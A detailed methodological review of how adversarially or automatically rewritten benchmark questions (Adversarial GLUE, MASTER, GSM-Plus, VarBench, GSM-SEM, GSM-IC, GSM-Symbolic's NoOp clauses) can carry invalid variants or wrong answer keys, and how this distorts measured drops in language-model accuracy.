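Both studies rank the attacks in the same order but report very different levels. Reviews altered by TextFooler kept their label almost as often as unaltered ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but with roughly 200 judgements per attack, a gap of a few points could have gone undetected. The two results are compatible because a review usually gives several signs of whether its author liked the film, and it can lose one or two without its label changing. An arithmetic problem usually states each fact only once, so the stricter standard is the better guide for mathematics benchmarks.

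### Failures that survived checking

*Adversarial GLUE* is the best evidence from the period that models had some real weaknesses, even if most successful attacks are invalid. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) applied 14 attack methods to five tasks from GLUE, a widely used set of language-understanding tests. The methods included word substitutions, paraphrases, distracting additions and examples written by people. Five annotators checked each text from the word-substitution and paraphrasing attacks, and it stayed in the benchmark only if at least four of them gave it the original label.

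The paper's abstract says that around 90% of the generated examples changed the meaning or misled the annotators. That figure overstates what the annotators found because it includes examples they never saw. The researchers first removed every example that failed to fool two further models, and every word-level example that changed more than 15% of the words. For the word-level attacks, these automatic filters removed 77% to 85% of the examples, depending on the task. The annotators then rejected 53% to 71% of the rest.

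Even those rates are hard to interpret. Individual annotators chose the correct label for only 80% to 89% of unaltered examples, depending on the task. If their mistakes were independent, the four-out-of-five rule would have rejected about 9% to 25% of valid texts. The annotators also saw only texts that had fooled three models, and selecting texts this way favours those whose answer key is wrong.

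Models still did badly on the filtered benchmark. ELECTRA (Large) averaged 93.2 on GLUE but 41.7 on Adversarial GLUE. The best model tested, DeBERTa (Large), fell from 92.7 to 60.9. These models date from 2018 to 2021 and are far weaker than current ones. But they failed on many texts whose labels people had confirmed, so some of the failures were real.

These scores do not show how common such failures were. The machine-altered texts were in the benchmark because they had fooled models, so low scores on them were likely. Wang and colleagues respond that ELECTRA, which was not used to select the texts, scored lower than RoBERTa, which was. This is good evidence that different models shared the same weaknesses, but little evidence of how they would handle ordinary rewording. The average also includes examples written by people, which were often harder. DeBERTa scored 65% on TextFooler's substitutions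 but only 23% on one of the human-written sets.

### The same search with language models

By 2025, language models could do the rewriting, and attacks no longer had to proceed one word at a time. *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (Hou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MASTER, which uses three models. The rewriter receives a problem and its answer, with instructions to keep the core meaning but make a wrong answer more likely. The target model then tries to solve the new version, and a verifier judges whether the meaning is unchanged and whether the target's answer is wrong. The search stops if both are true; otherwise, the rewriter receives the verdict and tries again. Five of these exchanges run in parallel for up to three rounds each, which allows up to 15 rewrites per problem.

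In one example, Marie pays $50 for a $12 chicken meal, five packs of milk at $3 each, four apples at $1.50 each and some boxes of pizza at $8.50 each, so she ordered two boxes. The first rewrite only rearranged the details, and the target solved it. The second added two bottles of water at $0.50 each and a $2 discount. Marie would then have ordered about 2.1 boxes, so the verifier rejected the problem as infeasible. In the third, she picked up three bottles of water but returned them before checkout. The answer was still two, but the target subtracted the price of the water and answered five, which ended the search.

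Hou and colleagues ran the search on 300 GSM8K problems that each target model had already solved. The search found rewrites that caused failures on 94% of the problems for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the weakest of the five models in the main experiment, and on 47% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the strongest. These models were small even by 2025 standards.

Most of these failures appear to involve valid variants. Three graduate-level annotators checked 120 of the variants, from GSM8K and the harder MATH-500, and judged 117 valid, a much higher share than for the word-substitution attacks. With 95% confidence, no more than about 6% of the variants are invalid.

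The result may not carry over to stronger targets. Suppose a target never errs on valid variants, but each rewrite has a 1% chance of being invalid, passing the verifier and leading the target to an answer that differs from the key. After 15 rewrites, the search would report false failures on 14% of problems. Hou and colleagues also attacked Qwen3-235B-Thinking on AIME 2025 competition problems and reported failures on 23% of those it had originally solved, but the human check did not cover this experiment.

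Repeated attempts also increase the chance of recording a random error as a failure. A model that errs at random on 3% of valid variants would fail at least once in 15 attempts on 37% of problems. To measure this effect, Hou and colleagues gave two of the target models the unaltered problem as many times as MASTER had queried them. On GSM8K, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct failed at least once on 68% of problems, compared with 94% under MASTER. The figures for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B were 39% and 62%. The rewriting therefore added 26 and 22 percentage points, and about two-thirds of the reported failure rate might have appeared without it. The comparison is inexact because the repeated runs allowed more randomness in the models' answers than the main experiment did.

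When the same two models tried the failing GSM8K variants five more times, they succeeded in 47% and 54% of attempts. Hou and colleagues conclude that the weaknesses are reproducible, which is fair, since the models had solved all the original problems. But Llama's reported accuracy of 2.7% under MASTER measures its performance on the worst of up to 15 versions tried in the search, so it doesn't estimate how often the model would solve a typical rewording.

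Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RIDE*, moved the search into the training of the rewriter. They gave 2,000 mathematics questions to 35 language models and used the results to estimate each question's difficulty with the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. If a model has ability θ and a question has difficulty *d*, the model assumes

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d))

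The researchers used these estimates to train a ranker that predicts which of two questions is harder. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to rewrite questions, rewarding it when the ranker rated the new version harder than the original. This still rewards rewrites that make models fail, although the process does not stop at the first failure. It may also reward questions with a wrong answer key, which the Rasch model would rate as very difficult. As a safeguard, a second reward depended on whether GPT-5-mini judged the rewrite correct.

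Li and colleagues used the rewriter on 40 problems from the AMC competition and 30 from AIME, removed faulty rewrites with GPT-5, and then had people check the answers. They report that accuracy fell by an average of 21.73% across 26 models, measured relative to the original accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as a 25% drop. Even if every variant is valid, this is weak evidence of poor robustness, because the rewriter is meant to make problems harder and gives each one a new solution and answer.

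### Why high similarity is weak evidence

Hauser and colleagues found that people accepted word swaps with higher similarity scores more often. But BAE, which had the highest sentence-similarity threshold of the four attacks they studied, had the worst results. BAE uses BERT to suggest words that fit a gap in the text, and "terrible" fits most of the gaps that "wonderful" does. A high threshold limits how much of a sentence the attack can change, but one such swap is enough to reverse the meaning of a review.

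A problem from the MASTER study shows that a small change in wording can change the answer to a math problem. Grace weighs 125 pounds, and "Alex weighs 2 pounds less than 4 times what Grace weighs". Their combined weight is 623 pounds. Changing "less" to "more" leaves 21 of the problem's 22 words the same, but the answer becomes 627. A rule that accepted any rewrite with at least 80% of its words unchanged would accept this one with 623 still marked as correct, and would still accept it after three more substitutions.

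The same rule would reject MASTER's own rewrite of the problem, which makes Grace a marathon runner and Alex her coach, and adds a remark about training gear whose weight "can be ignored". The answer is still 623, but the rewrite is 62 words long, so even if it kept all 22 original words, they would make up only 35% of it.

Scores based on sentence embeddings handle paraphrases better than word counts do, but they can also miss small edits that change the meaning. The change from "hardly memorable" to "just memorable" passed both of TextFooler's similarity checks. The attack changed only one word, so it compared the result with the original, and drift over several edits cannot explain the miss. Such errors are harder to detect in long questions, because one altered word is about 5% of a 22-word problem but only 0.5% of a 200-word one, and it can change the answer just as easily in either.

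## How templates and language models break questions, 2023 to 2026

Most rewriting pipelines apply a chosen kind of change to each seed question and test models on the results, rather than searching for rewrites that make models fail. This avoids the selection that spoiled many adversarial attacks, but each kind of change still produces its own typical faults in the questions.

*GSM-Plus* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024) compared eight kinds of rewrite. GPT-4 rewrote each of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions in all eight ways, and human annotators then checked the 10,552 variants. In one original question, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The table shows how each kind of rewrite changes this question, and what share of GPT-4's rewrites of that kind the annotators accepted.

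| Rewrite | Effect on the duck question | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The wording changes and the facts stay | 97.5% |
| More digits | 16 eggs become 1,600 | 92.6% |
| New numbers | 16 eggs become 20 | 91.5% |
| Distractor | Janet feeds two eggs to a parrot, and a neighbour replaces them | 88.3% |
| Deleted condition | The number of eggs laid disappears | 87.8% |
| Decimals and fractions | $2 becomes $2.50 | 84.2% |
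| Added step | Two more eggs go into a hair mask | 75.8% |
| Reversal | The question gives Janet's income and asks for the price of an egg | 29.8% |

The annotators rejected invalid rewrites, but also those that lacked the intended change, made other changes or went beyond grade-school level. Overall they revised 18.85% of the variants, so the share that was invalid in the sense used here must have been lower, unless they missed many faults.

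The five annotators first had to pass a test on 24 variants. At least three of them judged each of 1,000 randomly chosen variants, and they agreed 90% of the time. But Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.567. So even for grade-school arithmetic, trained people disagree about whether some rewrites are acceptable. Other people who answered a sample of the finished set scored about 98%, so the set seems to be mostly sound.

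Correcting the faulty variants increased GPT-4's measured drop from 5.9 to 7.7 points, although such corrections usually shrink it. GPT-4 scored 93.25% on the seeds, 87.36% on its own unedited variants and 85.58% on the corrected ones. One likely reason for the increase is that some unedited rewrites had left out the change meant to make the question harder. The deleted-condition questions, which a model gets right only by pointing out that information is missing, also contribute to the drop. Without them, GPT-4's drop is 5.1 points.

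### New numbers in a template

Qian, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *VarBench*, turned GSM8K questions into templates that can produce fresh variants for every evaluation. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model lists the numbers in the seed question as named variables, replaces them in the text with placeholders, and writes a short Python function that calculates the answer from the variables.
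2. Experts check that the variables match both the function's inputs and the placeholders, and that the function returns the seed's answer when it runs on the seed's numbers. If any check fails, the model tries again.
3. The model proposes a range of values for each variable. Crowdworkers check whether the ranges make sense, and experts look at the function and the question again.
4. A program draws new values from the ranges, inserts them into the text and runs the function to get the new answer key.

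In one seed question, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white fibre, for a total of 3 bolts. The function calculates the total by multiplying the number of blue bolts by 1.5. The model proposed any whole number from 1 to 100 for the blue bolts, and the reviewers restricted the range to even numbers so that the number of white bolts would also be whole.

The reviewers changed about 60% of the ranges and corrected 15% of the functions. Those functions had already returned the right answer for the seed's numbers, but one set of values is a weak test. A function that always added one bolt to the blue fibre would also return 3 for the robe.

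New numbers can also violate a constraint that the seed happened to satisfy. In another question, Maddy buys pizza for 39 people. Each pizza serves three and costs $15, so she needs 13 pizzas and spends $195. In a variant there are 235 people, and each pizza serves six and costs $80. Dividing gives 39.17 pizzas, but she can only buy whole ones, so she needs 40, for $3,200. The VarBench key is correct, but a function that only divided and multiplied would have passed the test on the seed and then returned $3,133.33 for the variant.

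The prompt that asks the model for value ranges contains worked examples, and two of them have this kind of fault. In one, John arm-wrestles between 1 and 100 people and beats between 1% and 100% of them. He loses to a whole number of people for only 520 of the 10,000 possible pairs of values. For the rest, the function rounds down, so the answer is a whole number but the question still doesn't make sense. If John wrestles 37 people and beats 53% of them, he loses to 17.39 people, and the answer key gives 17.

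In the other example, James hires a carriage for one to seven hours, some of them free. He pays one price for the first paid hour and a higher price for each hour after that. The ranges allow every hour to be free, but the function still charges for a first paid hour and then subtracts one hour at the higher price. The result is negative, −$15 with the seed's prices. If the program draws values uniformly from these ranges, this happens about a quarter of the time. The human reviewers may have caught such cases in the finished benchmark, but the model learned from examples that contained them.

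Zhou and colleagues found further faults when they ran their own implementation of VarBench. Some functions crashed because they used undefined variables or attempted impossible operations, and others ran but returned the wrong answer. A test run catches the crashes, and comparing the output with a known answer catches some of the wrong functions. Neither check catches the question about a week with 8 days, described earlier. VarBench prompts the model to replace every number in the text, which can turn a fixed fact such as the length of a week into a variable. Zhou and colleagues present these as faults in candidate questions, some of which later checks would have removed.

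The templates also carry over faults from the seed questions. For VarBench, Qian and colleagues found seven faulty questions in GSM8K, including one in which two people each eat 4 apples a day and the published solution adds 4 and 1. Vendrow and colleagues found 27 in a sample of only 300, so the VarBench reviewers probably missed many or applied a looser standard.

A program at least calculates reliably. Its answer key is based on the correct product of 59 and 94, which is 5,546. In discussing one model's errors, Qian and colleagues mistakenly say the model was correct to calculate the product as 5,586.

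Even when the answer key is right, new numbers often make the arithmetic harder. One seed question asks for the price of two $30 shirts at a 40% discount, and its variant asks for the price of 52 shirts at $13 each with a 59% discount. Llama 3 Instruct 8B chose the right steps for the variant but multiplied incorrectly. Its accuracy fell from 75.8% on GSM8K to 39.4% on the VarBench version, while paraphrasing the questions left it at 75.4%. Qian and colleagues take the drops as a sign of contamination, but harder multiplication would produce the same pattern, since paraphrasing doesn't change the numbers.

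### Rewording and changing the story

A paraphrase can go wrong by losing a condition or changing what the question asks for. The correct answer to the duck question is $18. Leaving out the four eggs for baking would change it to $26, and asking how many eggs Janet sells would change it to 9. GPT-4 seldom made such mistakes; its acceptance rate was 97.5%.

The risk grows when the rewriter is also allowed to change the story. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) had language models write new scenarios that were supposed to keep the original calculation and answer. Some of the models started from the seed question, and others from its solution. A program checked that the numbers matched, a model judge screened the results, and two people reviewed every variant. The reviewers rated fewer than 3% of the variants below the quality threshold, and the published set contains only variants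 they approved.

One example in the paper still appears to be faulty. In the first version, Arjun goes to a store with $1,100 and spends all but $11. He buys 4 packs of crackers at $0.25 each and spends the rest on pretzels at $1 each, so he buys 1,088 pretzels. In another version, Priya "spent $1100" on fruit baskets and vegetable baskets at the same prices and gets 1% of her money back as change. If she spent $1,100, the answer is 1,099, regardless of her change. The intended answer is presumably still 1,088, which requires reading "spent" as "had". Singh and colleagues present the second version as logically equivalent but harder for models because it gives the change as a percentage, but some of the extra failures may come from the word "spent".

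One step in the pipeline makes such cases more likely to survive. Three models not used in the final evaluation first answer each variant. If all three answer correctly or all three answer incorrectly, the variant must pass an additional similarity test. Variants on which the models disagree skip this test. Models may disagree because a question is hard, but also because it has two readings. The step therefore has a milder form of the selection effect found in adversarial attacks, and the human reviewers receive a more doubtful set of questions.

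Rewording can also repair a faulty seed. One GSM8K question asks how much Watson earned in April from his daily shifts and weekly bonuses, but doesn't give the number of working weeks. A variant specifies four weeks, and models did better on it. If enough rewrites repair their seeds, the measured drop in accuracy will be smaller than the true drop.

### Inserting a sentence

A different test leaves the seed's text in place and adds a sentence that should not change the answer. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, built the benchmark GSM-IC this way from 100 GSM8K problems. They wrote sentence templates with slots for a person and a number, such as one giving the person's shoe size, and placed the completed sentence just before the question. Combining different sentences, names and numbers gave 58,052 variants.

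The added sentence may change the answer. Shi and colleagues took particular care with money, because a reader might assume that family members share it. The sentence can also make an existing word ambiguous. In one problem, Kim plants cherry pits and sells some of the saplings, and the solver must find how many "she" has left. After a new sentence about potatoes that Kim's mother planted, "she" could mean either woman, so the researchers replaced it with "Kim". They report checking by hand that every added sentence was acceptable English and left the answer unchanged.

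That check did not require the new facts to be plausible. In the paper's first example, Jessica is 24 and Claire is 18, and the added sentence says that Claire's father was three times Jessica's age twenty years ago. That makes him 12 at the time and 14 when Claire was born. Other templates take numbers far outside the seed's range, and the paper's illustration lists 5,000 as a possible shoe size. An implausible added fact doesn't affect the requested answer, but it could lead a careful model to flag the premise as doubtful.

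With step-by-step prompting, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 scored 95% on the seeds and 72.4% on a sample of 4,000 variants. The implausible numbers are unlikely to explain this drop, because the model did slightly better when the added number was far outside the seed's range than when it was similar to the seed's numbers. When Shi and colleagues sampled 20 responses to each variant, at least one matched the key for 99.7% of them, so very few keys can be plainly wrong. This is weaker evidence against ambiguity, because 20 responses may include both readings of a question.

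The 95% is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose only seeds that at least one prompting method had solved. Their stricter score, which requires a correct answer to every variant of a seed, was 6%. The sample had about 40 variants per seed, so if 1% of variants were invalid and the faults were independent, a third of the seeds would have at least one invalid variant.

The distractors in GSM-Plus are more complicated. The two eggs for the parrot reduce Janet's supply, and the answer stays the same only because the neighbour replaces them. If a rewriter left out the neighbour, the answer would change to $14. Li and colleagues list adding distractors that affect the answer as one of GPT-4's typical faults.

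### Altering a condition

Changing what happens in a problem creates more opportunities for error, because the new condition has to fit all the old ones. Annotators rejected about a quarter of GPT-4's rewrites that added a step. One rewrite in the finished set describes a raspberry bush with six clusters of 20 fruit and 67 single ones. A bird eats 15 raspberries from one cluster, and a squirrel takes three clusters. The answer key gives 112, which is correct only if the squirrel took three full clusters. If one of the three was the cluster the bird had eaten from, 127 remain. Li and colleagues use this question to illustrate a failure by GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model's answer of 45 is wrong on either reading, but a model that answered 127 would also be marked wrong.

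Reversal was by far the least reliable method. The rewriter has to state the old answer as a fact, remove one of the original facts and ask for it instead. If it leaves that fact in, the question contains its own answer, and if it omits the old answer, there may not be enough information to solve the question.

A reversal can also fail when the rewriter makes all these edits correctly. The original pizza calculation rounds up, so reversing it does not give a single answer. Suppose the reversed problem says that Maddy spent $195 on pizzas that cost $15 and serve three people each, buying no more than she needed, and asks how many people she fed. She bought 13 pizzas, which is the right number for 37, 38 or 39 people, so there are three solutions. If the rewriter changes the total to $200, there are none, because no whole number of $15 pizzas costs that much.

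Converting whole numbers to fractions can create a similar ambiguity. In the duck question, Li and colleagues' example changes the number of eggs Janet eats from three to "1/4" and the price to $2.50. "Eats three" is clear without a noun, but "eats 1/4" could mean a quarter of an egg, which gives daily earnings of $29.38, or a quarter of the eggs, which gives $20.

### Editing answer options

Multiple-choice questions outside mathematics often contain no numbers to change, so Qian and colleagues changed the options instead. A language model suggested new correct and incorrect options, and experts checked whether each was classified correctly. The correct answer then depends on which options appear together.

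Their main example asks which technology was developed most recently. The original answer is the cellular telephone. The suggested replacements for it include the electric car, and the suggested wrong options include the vacuum cleaner. The first electric cars appeared in the late 19th century, before the powered vacuum cleaner, so a question that combined the two would have a wrong answer key. Someone who thought of modern electric cars could easily approve both lists.

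Another technique replaces the correct option with "none of the other answers" and makes that the new key, so a model can no longer score by recognising the familiar answer. But the new key is correct only if every other option is wrong, whereas the original question only needed the other options to be worse than the correct one.

Replacing the correct option with "none of the other answers" can invalidate a question whose options overlap. For example, a question from CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of everyday knowledge, asks what someone must do before they shop. The expected answer is "get money", and the other options include "have money" and "bring cash". Qian and colleagues list it among 29 faulty questions they found in the benchmark, because the options overlap. Someone who knows the expected answer can still choose "get money" in the original question. After the replacement, "have money"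 is a good answer, but a model that chooses it is marked wrong.

Medical exam questions that ask for the best treatment carry the same risk, because the second-best treatment may also be acceptable. Someone with clinical knowledge therefore has to check that each remaining option is wrong, and discard the question if any is defensible.

### Measured error rates of three rewriters

Zhou and colleagues measured how often three older methods, Auto-Dataset, ITD and VarBench, produce invalid variants of questions from GSM8K and from MATH, a set of competition problems at five levels of difficulty. Auto-Dataset generates new questions similar to the seed. ITD (inference-time decontamination) rewords the seed while trying to keep its calculation. They compared these methods with their own system, RePro, which keeps a variant only if a computer-checked proof supports its answer.

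The table's last column gives the published share of variants with a correct key. The other columns are differences between the published rates, calculated on the assumption that a variant can have a correct key only if the question is well-defined and feasible.

| Method and benchmark | Ill-defined | Infeasible | Sound question, wrong key | Correct key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-Dataset, GSM8K | 0.4% | 0.4% | 12.1% | 87.10% |
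| ITD, GSM8K | 0% | 0.8% | 10.1% | 89.11% |
| VarBench, GSM8K | 2.0% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 95.14% |
| Auto-Dataset, MATH | 1.6% | 2.2% | 16.2% | 79.99% |
| ITD, MATH | 1.7% | 0.4% | 16.7% | 81.15% |
| VarBench, MATH | 3.5% | 3.0% | 6.2% | 87.36% |

For Auto-Dataset and ITD, wrong answer keys were by far the most common fault. Their share of correct keys fell from around 90% on the two easiest levels of MATH to between 75% and 80% on the two hardest, while the share of well-defined and feasible questions changed little. VarBench calculates its keys with a program and had fewer wrong ones, but more of its questions were themselves faulty. On MATH, wrong keys were still its most common single fault. On GSM8K, the percentages correspond to only about a dozen invalid variants in all, too few to rank the causes.

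VarBench's advantage on MATH may be partly due to selection, since it produced variants for only 58.76% of the problems. The MATH averages also give extra weight to hard problems. The researchers kept sampling at each difficulty level until about 200 problems had passed RePro's checks. Few of the hardest problems passed, so more of them had to be sampled, and they make up about a third of the sample. A more even mix of levels would probably have given Auto-Dataset and ITD better averages.

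Error rates this high would badly distort a robustness score. If the seed questions were sound, a model that scores 97% on valid questions and matches the answer key on 10% of faulty ones would show a false drop of about 11 points on Auto-Dataset's GSM8K variants and 17 on its MATH variants. For VarBench, the false drops would be about 4 and 11 points.

To check the measurements, Zhou and colleagues had human auditors judge 2,400 variants, 600 from each of the three methods and 600 from RePro. Each group of 600 contained 100 from GSM8K and 100 from each level of MATH. The auditors saw the seed question, the variant and its key, but not the automatic verdicts or the proofs. They judged whether each variant was well-defined, whether it was feasible and whether its key was correct. All 7,200 judgements matched the pipeline's verdicts.

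If the audit is accurate, finding no faults in 600 RePro variants puts RePro's invalid rate below about 0.5% with 95% confidence. But perfect agreement between the auditors and the pipeline is hard to believe. If each of the 7,200 judgements independently had a 99.9% chance of matching the pipeline, the chance that all of them would match is less than 0.1%. The GSM-Plus annotators agreed with one another only 90% of the time, on easier questions. Zhou and colleagues do not report how often their auditors disagreed with one another or how they settled doubtful cases. People had also helped to settle ambiguous cases in the original measurements, so the pipeline's verdicts were not purely automatic.

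The published figures also contain at least one error. A second set of results covers only the questions that RePro could also rewrite, about 219 of the 248 from GSM8K. Auto-Dataset's share of correct keys in this subset is 80.65%, which means about 42 wrong keys, but the full set contains only 32. The human check is still good evidence that many of the older methods' keys were wrong, since a wrong key is usually easy to confirm by solving the problem. It is weaker evidence about ambiguity, where people are more likely to disagree, and it does not establish the rates to a fraction of a percentage point.

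## The dispute over irrelevant clauses in GSM-Symbolic, 2024 to 2026

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh et al., 2024), a widely discussed paper from a team at Apple, reported in October 2024 that language models lost accuracy when the names and numbers in GSM8K questions changed, and lost far more when a question contained an extra clause with no bearing on the answer. The paper concluded that the models of the time were not capable of genuine logical reasoning. Critics have disputed the smaller drops on statistical grounds, and the larger ones because many of the extra clauses may have been relevant.

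### Templates and NoOp clauses

GSM-Symbolic turned each of 100 randomly chosen questions from GSM8K's test set into a template. The templates are similar to VarBench's but vary names as well as numbers. They include conditions, such as divisibility, to keep the answers whole numbers. Drawing 50 sets of values per template produced 5,000 variants.

Automated checks confirmed that the seed's values no longer appeared in the template, met its conditions and produced the seed's answer. People read ten random variants from each template. After testing all 25 models, the researchers also reread every question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. These checks should catch most wrong answer keys, but they are less likely to catch faults that occur only with some values. Reading ten variants would miss a fault that affects 5% of a template's variants about 60% of the time. Ambiguous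 questions can also be missed, because at least two models will usually answer according to the intended meaning.

Three more sets change the difficulty. In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so 60 minutes cost $31. The easier set, M1, removes a clause. P1 adds a lower rate of $0.30 after 25 minutes, which brings the cost to $24. P2 also takes 25% off bills above $10, which brings it to $18. The longer problems require more work, so lower scores on them do not by themselves show poor robustness.

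The last set, GSM-NoOp, adds a statement that should have no effect on the answer. (In programming, a "no-op" is an instruction that does nothing.) In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

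Mirzadeh and colleagues do not say how they wrote these statements or whether anyone checked that each was irrelevant, whereas Shi and colleagues had fixed questions that an added sentence made ambiguous. The table shows the percentage accuracy of six of the models.

| Model | 100 seeds | New names and numbers | P2 | NoOp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
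| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |

The paper's headline figure, a drop of "up to 65%", is in percentage points. It refers to Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model that scored 83.7% on the full GSM8K test set and 18.0% on GSM-NoOp. The ordinary templates are a better baseline because the researchers added the NoOp statements to them. Against that baseline, Phi-3-mini lost 62.7 points and GPT-4o lost 31.8.

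### The case that the models were matching patterns

Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal. They argue that the models were instead repeating steps from remembered solutions, which this definition excludes. Problems in the training data mostly contained only the information needed to solve them, and a remark like the one about small kiwis may usually have called for subtraction. They also noticed that models often multiplied when a problem mentioned a discount, whatever the context.

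Changing the worked examples in the prompt did little to help. Each prompt in the main experiment contained eight solved GSM8K problems. The researchers replaced these with eight solved variants of the same question without the extra statement, and then with eight other NoOp questions whose solutions ignored the extra statement. With the NoOp examples, Llama 3 8B did no better than before and Phi-3 did slightly worse. Some weaker models improved considerably after seeing variants of the same question.

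Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as evidence of a deeper problem that examples and fine-tuning could not easily fix. The Los Angeles Times column *These Apple researchers just proved that AI bots can't think* (2024) quotes one of them, Mehrdad Farajtabar, on whether more data, larger models or more computing power could solve it: "We don't think so!"

### The statistical critique of the template drops

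Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov re-examined the published scores in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), a post for the machine-learning conference ICLR. Mirzadeh and colleagues had compared each model's 50 template scores with its seed score as if the seed score were exact, but it comes from only 100 questions. Phi-3.5-mini answered 88 of them correctly, which is compatible with a true accuracy of about 80% to 93%. Its template average of 82.1% is within that range.

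After accounting for this uncertainty, Ivanova and colleagues found a significant drop for only three of the 25 models, and a significant gain for Llama 3 8B. When they compared groups of seven largely unrelated models, they found weak evidence of a general decline.

Two of those four significant results may come from errors in the original paper's figures. The paper gives the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B the same template average, 74.6%, and the same standard deviation, although their seed scores are 61% and 74%. The two versions of Gemma 7B also share their template average and standard deviation. Separate tests would be very unlikely to produce such exact matches. If the base models' figures were copied from the instruction-tuned models, neither Llama 3 8B's gain nor Gemma 7B's drop is reliable.

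The critique also offers a simple explanation for why scores varied more on harder questions, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had attributed to pattern-matching. If a model answers each of 100 questions correctly with probability *p*, the standard deviation of its score in percentage points is

√(100p(1 − p))

This grows as *p* falls towards 50%. For GPT-4o, the formula predicts 2.2 points on the ordinary templates (1.9 observed) and 3.2 on P2 (3.4 observed).

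In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops in accuracy on their templated questions are not significant under these assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. They argue that someone who truly understands a grade-school question should solve it every time, whatever names it contains, so variation itself suggests a lack of understanding. That is a reasonable standard for consistency, but a model can be inconsistent without doing worse on new questions than on the seed questions.

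Ivanova and colleagues had no results for individual questions, so their test for each model ignored the fact that seeds and variants share templates. This makes real drops harder to detect. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the open models again and fitted

log-odds of a correct answer = b₀ + b₁ × variant + u

to each model's results. Here *variant* is 1 for a variant and 0 for a seed, and *u* is the difficulty of the template. The drop was significant for 8 of the 20 models. Chance alone would be expected to produce about one such result, so some of the drops are probably real, but most models showed no clear decline.

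Larger numbers account for part of the decline. The paper's sample template cannot reproduce its seed question, as Ivanova and colleagues had pointed out. The seed has 62 toys, including 14 bouncy balls, while the template draws totals between 100 and 500 and bouncy balls between 85 and 200. Długosz and colleagues confirmed that numbers in the variants tend to be larger. When they added a measure of number size to their formula, four of the eight drops were no longer statistically significant, though they may not have been zero. Phi-2's drop disappeared when the model wrote a Python function for a computer to run, which suggests that it had chosen the right steps and then miscalculated.

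Arithmetic errors do not explain all the drops. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the calculations in Gemma 2 9B's responses and found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the templates. On a problem with four calculations, this difference would lower accuracy by about 2 points, but the model's accuracy fell by 8 points. Długosz and colleagues found no explanation for the model's decline other than patterns learned from training data.

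The NoOp result is much harder to dismiss on statistical grounds, because Ivanova and colleagues found that every model did significantly worse on NoOp than on the seeds. The remaining dispute is over whether the NoOp questions were valid.

### The 2026 re-run

In March 2026, researchers repeated the test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released GSM-NoOp, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write a new distractor for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, ten from each template. They used the original paper's three examples as a guide and instructed the model to avoid ambiguous clauses. Removing malformed results left 945 questions.

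Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 then labelled each of the 945 distractors as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant. GPT-5.5 labelled only 117 (12.4%) as truly irrelevant.

Accuracy on the unaudited questions fell by almost as much as in the original study. On the 117 questions that passed GPT-5.5's audit, it fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers concluded that the models had reasonably judged that the added information might matter.

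One of the clauses that passed was "4 of the boys are siblings of some of the girls", which does not change how many children there are. In one that failed, a later review found three of Qasim's baskets to be "2-pointers instead of 3-pointers". His total should drop by three points if the question's figures date from before the review, but stay the same if they already include the correction. The answer key follows the second reading, but the first is at least as natural, so a model that subtracts three points has not made an obvious mistake.

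GPT-4o is the most useful comparison because the researchers tested the version that was current in October 2024. Later improvements to the model therefore cannot explain why its drop disappeared on the audited questions.

If GPT-4o lost about 32 points on the full set, as in 2024, and almost nothing on the 12% of questions that passed the audit, it must have lost about 36 points on those that failed. It would then have matched the answer key on nearly 60% of the rejected questions, which is a plausible value of *g* for questions with two readings.

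### How much the re-run shows

The similar overall drop is only weak evidence that the new distractors are like Apple's, because a set with a few badly faulty clauses could produce the same drop as one with many mildly misleading ones. The re-run also left out the small open models that had the largest drops in 2024, so it does not show that ambiguity caused those drops.

The audited sample of 117 questions is small, but large enough to rule out a drop as large as the original one. With a 32-point drop, GPT-4o would have missed about 37 more questions. A much smaller effect could have gone unnoticed. If the distractor caused an error on 5% of such questions, a sample of this size would contain two or fewer of these errors about 6% of the time.

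The two auditors, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus, agreed only weakly, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.32. Claude kept 36% of the distractors, while GPT-5.5 kept 12%. If the kappa refers to the decision to keep or reject a question, Claude must have kept roughly 100 of the 117 questions that GPT-5.5 kept, so they differed mainly in how strict they were. The drop was also indistinguishable from zero on the roughly 340 questions Claude kept, so the result does not depend on using the stricter auditor.

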